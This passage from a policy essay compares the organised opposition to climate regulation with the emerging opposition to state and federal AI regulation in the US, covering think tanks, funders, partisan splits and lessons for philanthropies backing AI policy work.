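The difference over evidence matters most for judging motives. Critics can show that a company disputing a thermometer record is wrong, and can use its internal memos to show that it knew. Nobody can check a forecast about future AI in the same way, so it will be harder for critics to prove that a sceptic is dishonest, and for sceptics to prove that a warning is exaggerated. But some disputes about AI risk, such as those about harm to children, already concern things that have happened.

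The opposition to climate policy was also only partly unified. Drexel University's *Exposing the Networks of Climate Action Opposition, It's Not Just Oil…* (2019) reports that Robert Brulle found more than 2,000 organisations in twelve coalitions against climate action. Electric utilities, coal companies and railways were the largest sectors. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) calls the opposition "an amalgam of loosely coordinated groups" and warns against treating it as a single body.

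Chesapeake Energy, a gas producer, was a rough equivalent of Anthropic in the climate debate. Between 2007 and 2010, the Sierra Club took about $26 million from people and businesses connected with the company, which helped pay for its campaign against coal. Gas competes with coal, so Chesapeake stood to gain if the campaign succeeded, but the Sierra Club's case against coal was sound. Critics who see Anthropic's gifts as an attack on its rivals could cite this as a precedent, though it also shows that a self-interested donor can fund a well-founded campaign.

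### A party that has not made up its mind

Republicans disagree about AI more than they did about carbon limits in 2010. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes objections from 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general to the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. All but a few House Republicans (215 voted yes, by Center for American Progress Action's count) supported the 2025 budget bill that contained the ban, but it was also Trump's tax bill, so the vote is weak evidence of their views on AI.

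The Republicans who objected had different reasons. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy saw pre-emption as federal overreach. Senator Josh Hawley wants strict rules, including a ban on AI chatbots for minors. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) found Republicans split over copyright and over whether platforms should be liable for harm to children. The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* describes a backlash from Hawley and Florida Governor Ron DeSantis after Trump's order against state AI laws.

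Both Republicans and Democrats are divided over pre-emption. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act that would stop states from regulating AI model development for three years. The Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) reports that 203 legislators from 42 states objected, led by a Democrat from Massachusetts and a Republican from Ohio.

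The parties may not stay internally divided over AI. Republicans were also divided over climate until about twenty years after the counter-movement began. AI has been a political issue for only a few years, so the parties may lack a firm line just because the issue is new.

### Climate groups that now work on AI

Some organisations in the climate counter-movement have moved into AI policy, and the movement's structure helps to explain which ones. Brulle and colleagues describe two kinds of group: large conservative institutions that work on many subjects, and mid-sized ones that specialise in climate and energy. An organisation that objects to regulation in general can apply that objection to a new industry fairly easily, while one with expertise only in climate has little to offer on AI.

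Americans for Prosperity, the advocacy group that the Koch brothers founded, has been the most active. In March 2025, in comments to the federal government, it asked for fewer rules on AI and on the energy that data centres need (Americans for Prosperity, 2025). Dembicki reports in *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* that the comments described more than 800 state proposals on AI as "couched in fear of the technology". The group also still opposes climate policy, and Grist and VTDigger's *How a Koch-funded campaign is trying to reverse climate action in Vermont* follows one of its recent campaigns.

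The clearest public link between the climate counter-movement and the AI industry's campaign is a letter that Americans for Prosperity led in January 2026. The letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), asked Congress to temporarily override some state AI laws. Forty-three organisations signed, including eleven state think tanks, three technology trade associations and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which DeSmog lists among groups that have denied man-made climate change. Build American AI, Leading the Future's advocacy arm, also signed.

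The coalition is narrower than it looks from the number of signatures. According to SourceWatch's *Americans for Prosperity*, two of the signatories, Concerned Veterans for America and The LIBRE Initiative, are names that Americans for Prosperity operates under. James Czerniawski, who signed for the Consumer Choice Center, had co-written the March 2025 comments as an Americans for Prosperity analyst.

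The letter argues that conflicting state laws raise prices, hurt small companies and weaken the United States against its competitors, and that existing laws would still apply. It doesn't deny that AI is risky. Its case is close to the Global Climate Coalition's against the Kyoto treaty, which also relied mainly on cost and foreign competition, so most of the resemblance is in the economic arguments rather than in denial of risk.

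Many of the state think tanks belong to the State Policy Network, an alliance of conservative institutes. Brulle's team considered its members for the 2021 list but rejected most of the candidates it reviewed, so membership alone does not make a think tank part of the climate counter-movement. The James Madison Institute in Florida signed the letter, and Longe (2026) praised the White House's framework on the institute's behalf in *The White House Got AI Right. Congress Could Still Get It Wrong*. Florida's Republican governor, however, opposed the federal campaign against state laws.

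Two other national conservative groups took similar positions. Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium* supported the 2025 ban. Power 107's *ALEC urges states to adopt 'light-touch' AI regulation* reports that the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, told them to rely on existing laws where they could.

The Heritage Foundation disagreed with them about the ban. Cochrane (2025) attacked it in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, published on Heritage's website. Heritage's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues that Congress should pass federal standards before it considers overriding the states. This is an important exception because Heritage is one of the three largest recipients of foundation grants in Brulle's data.

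Heritage wants to protect children and workers from technology companies, but it has shown much less interest in safety tests for the most powerful models, so its position offers little comfort to supporters of laws on advanced AI. Cochrane suggested narrow federal limits on bills that follow California's and Colorado's approach and "foist doomer AI standards" on everyone else. In Heritage's *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy*, Hodges proposes letting a developer register a model under one state's law, with some minimum federal protections. A company could then choose Texas, and California could not impose stricter rules on matters the Texas charter covered.

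The American Enterprise Institute and the Cato Institute did not sign the January letter. Their absence is weak evidence of disagreement, because writers at both have argued against heavy regulation of AI and research institutes often avoid joint letters. Scientific American attributed the climate position of Cato, the American Enterprise Institute and Heritage to a libertarian distrust of government. That distrust explains Cato's view of AI well enough, but not Heritage's, which owes more to social conservatives' distrust of Big Tech.

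The R Street Institute is a counterexample in the opposite direction. It supports a tax on greenhouse gases but signed the letter for pre-emption. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the Hewlett Foundation gave it grants as part of an effort to reach conservatives. A free-market group can accept a simple tax on pollution and still object to fifty states' separate rules for AI, so funders shouldn't assume that their allies on one issue will support them on the other.

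### Who paid for the AI work?

The public doesn't know who funds most of these organisations. The disclosure gap that Brulle found in the climate records also applies to think tanks' papers on AI. Charles Koch is a known patron of Americans for Prosperity, and Dembicki shows that his company has several reasons to want more data centres. It uses AI in its operations, its property arm has begun to build data centres, and it sells fossil fuels that can help to power them. But Koch has opposed nearly every kind of regulation for decades, and would probably oppose AI rules even without these interests.

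Technology companies were funding some of the same groups well before the fight over AI laws. The Guardian reported in 2019 that Google had funded more than a dozen organisations that opposed climate action, including Cato, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the State Policy Network. Google replied that supporting a group did not mean agreeing with it about climate. That is believable, because Google was buying green power at the time and had other reasons to support opponents of regulation. The payments show that a company can help sustain a counter-movement without sharing its aims.

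### What the climate record advises funders

The first practical lesson from climate for philanthropies that pay for AI policy expertise is to expect organised opposition once a law is near. Furuta, who led the study of 160 countries, says the opposing organisations are tied together by "their reaction to government policies" (Stanford University, 2025). Lobbying on the carbon cap peaked in the year the House passed it. In AI, three industry super PACs appeared within weeks of one another in late summer 2025, just as states were taking the lead in regulation, according to *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025).

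This lesson applies well to AI regulation, even after a vote. New York's governor removed the RAISE Act's audit requirements after the legislature had approved them, and the EU postponed rules that were already law. A funder that spends everything on getting a bill passed may have nothing left for the negotiations that decide what the law does. Funders have to set that money aside in advance, because a foundation's grant process can take longer than a governor's deadline for acting on a bill.

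Climate funders were also slow to build support beyond insiders. Edward Maibach, who studies climate communication, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2018 that the public supported action but the movement lacked people who felt strongly enough to be "a potent political force". AI policy has a similar gap between what people tell pollsters and what they vote on. Much of the philanthropic money has gone to researchers and policy specialists, though some groups have begun to organise. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Brad Carson also runs, collected more than 25,000 petitions in two weeks against the 2025 ban.

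Organising may achieve more on AI regulation than it did on climate policy. In 2009 local pressure had little effect on Republican senators who feared their own activists, but legislators in both parties are still open to persuasion about AI. Rules for a handful of large developers also wouldn't raise petrol bills, so supporters don't have to defend a cost that every household can see. But the best-organised people are fighting data centres, and their concerns about water and electricity have little to do with testing models. A coalition with them would add supporters, but it might change the campaign's goals.

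The advice to fund institutions for years rests on weaker evidence. Conservative foundations supported the same think tanks for decades, but nobody has measured whether longer grants caused their success. Events in AI policy provide some separate support. Encode and the Midas Project had to answer OpenAI's subpoenas while continuing their ordinary work, which is much easier with money that isn't tied to a project. California went from a veto to a signed law in exactly a year, too fast for a group that had to raise new money for each bill.

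Funders shouldn't commit to one policy for ten years. *Design to Win* organised a great deal of climate philanthropy around a single plan, and AI changes faster than the power industry does. The Chronicle of Philanthropy mentions one foundation, Chorus, that made ten-year commitments to organisations, which seems a better model than committing to a particular bill for that long. The same article notes that few climate funders had published any assessment of their work. An independent review of ClimateWorks, which became public only through a leak, found both brilliance and "an epic failure". AI funders could publish such reviews themselves, even though opponents would quote them.

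Meng and Rode's advice to compensate the likely losers is harder to apply to AI regulation. A government can divide carbon permits, which are worth money, among thousands of companies, but a safety test gives it nothing similar to distribute. Lawmakers have instead exempted smaller developers, which reduces the number of companies with a reason to object. But the exemptions did not win over Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups and helped pay for the attacks on Alex Bores.

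Lawmakers could offer AI developers protection from lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-licensed private bodies certify developers who volunteer for stricter oversight. In return, those developers would not be liable when customers misused their models. Ball has held posts at two institutions with Koch-related funding and later advised the White House on AI, so the idea could appeal to people who dislike conventional regulation.

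The drawback is that the loss shifts to people harmed by the misuse, who could no longer recover damages from the developer. A careless company might also choose not to volunteer. Trading federal standards for pre-emption has the same problem, because it turns state officials into opponents, as the response to the Great American AI Act showed. It may be impossible to write a strong AI law that nobody has good reason to fight, and a funder should be suspicious of a law that no company opposes.

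The last lesson is to keep the issue from belonging to one party. Climate funders never agreed on how to do this. In 2018, The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that some were trying to win over conservatives while others paid to mobilise the left against Republicans, and it thought the two strategies were working against each other. The campaign for AI regulation starts from a better position. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, published on Schneier on Security, argues that both parties have strong reasons to support state laws, and Public First has an arm for each party.

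Opponents are already trying to associate AI safety with the left. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* describes how Encode and another group from Washington and San Francisco campaigned for bills in Utah and Tennessee. In Tennessee they ran a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety. The description is unfriendly, but funders made the criticism easier to make. Dustin Moskovitz, the field's largest donor, has also given heavily to Democrats. Local leadership and more Republican donors would answer the criticism better than a local-sounding name.

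Advocates who treat AI safety as a Democratic project would still need Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill. A law passed by one party alone may also not last. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act without Republican votes, and Republicans later cut back its tax credits.
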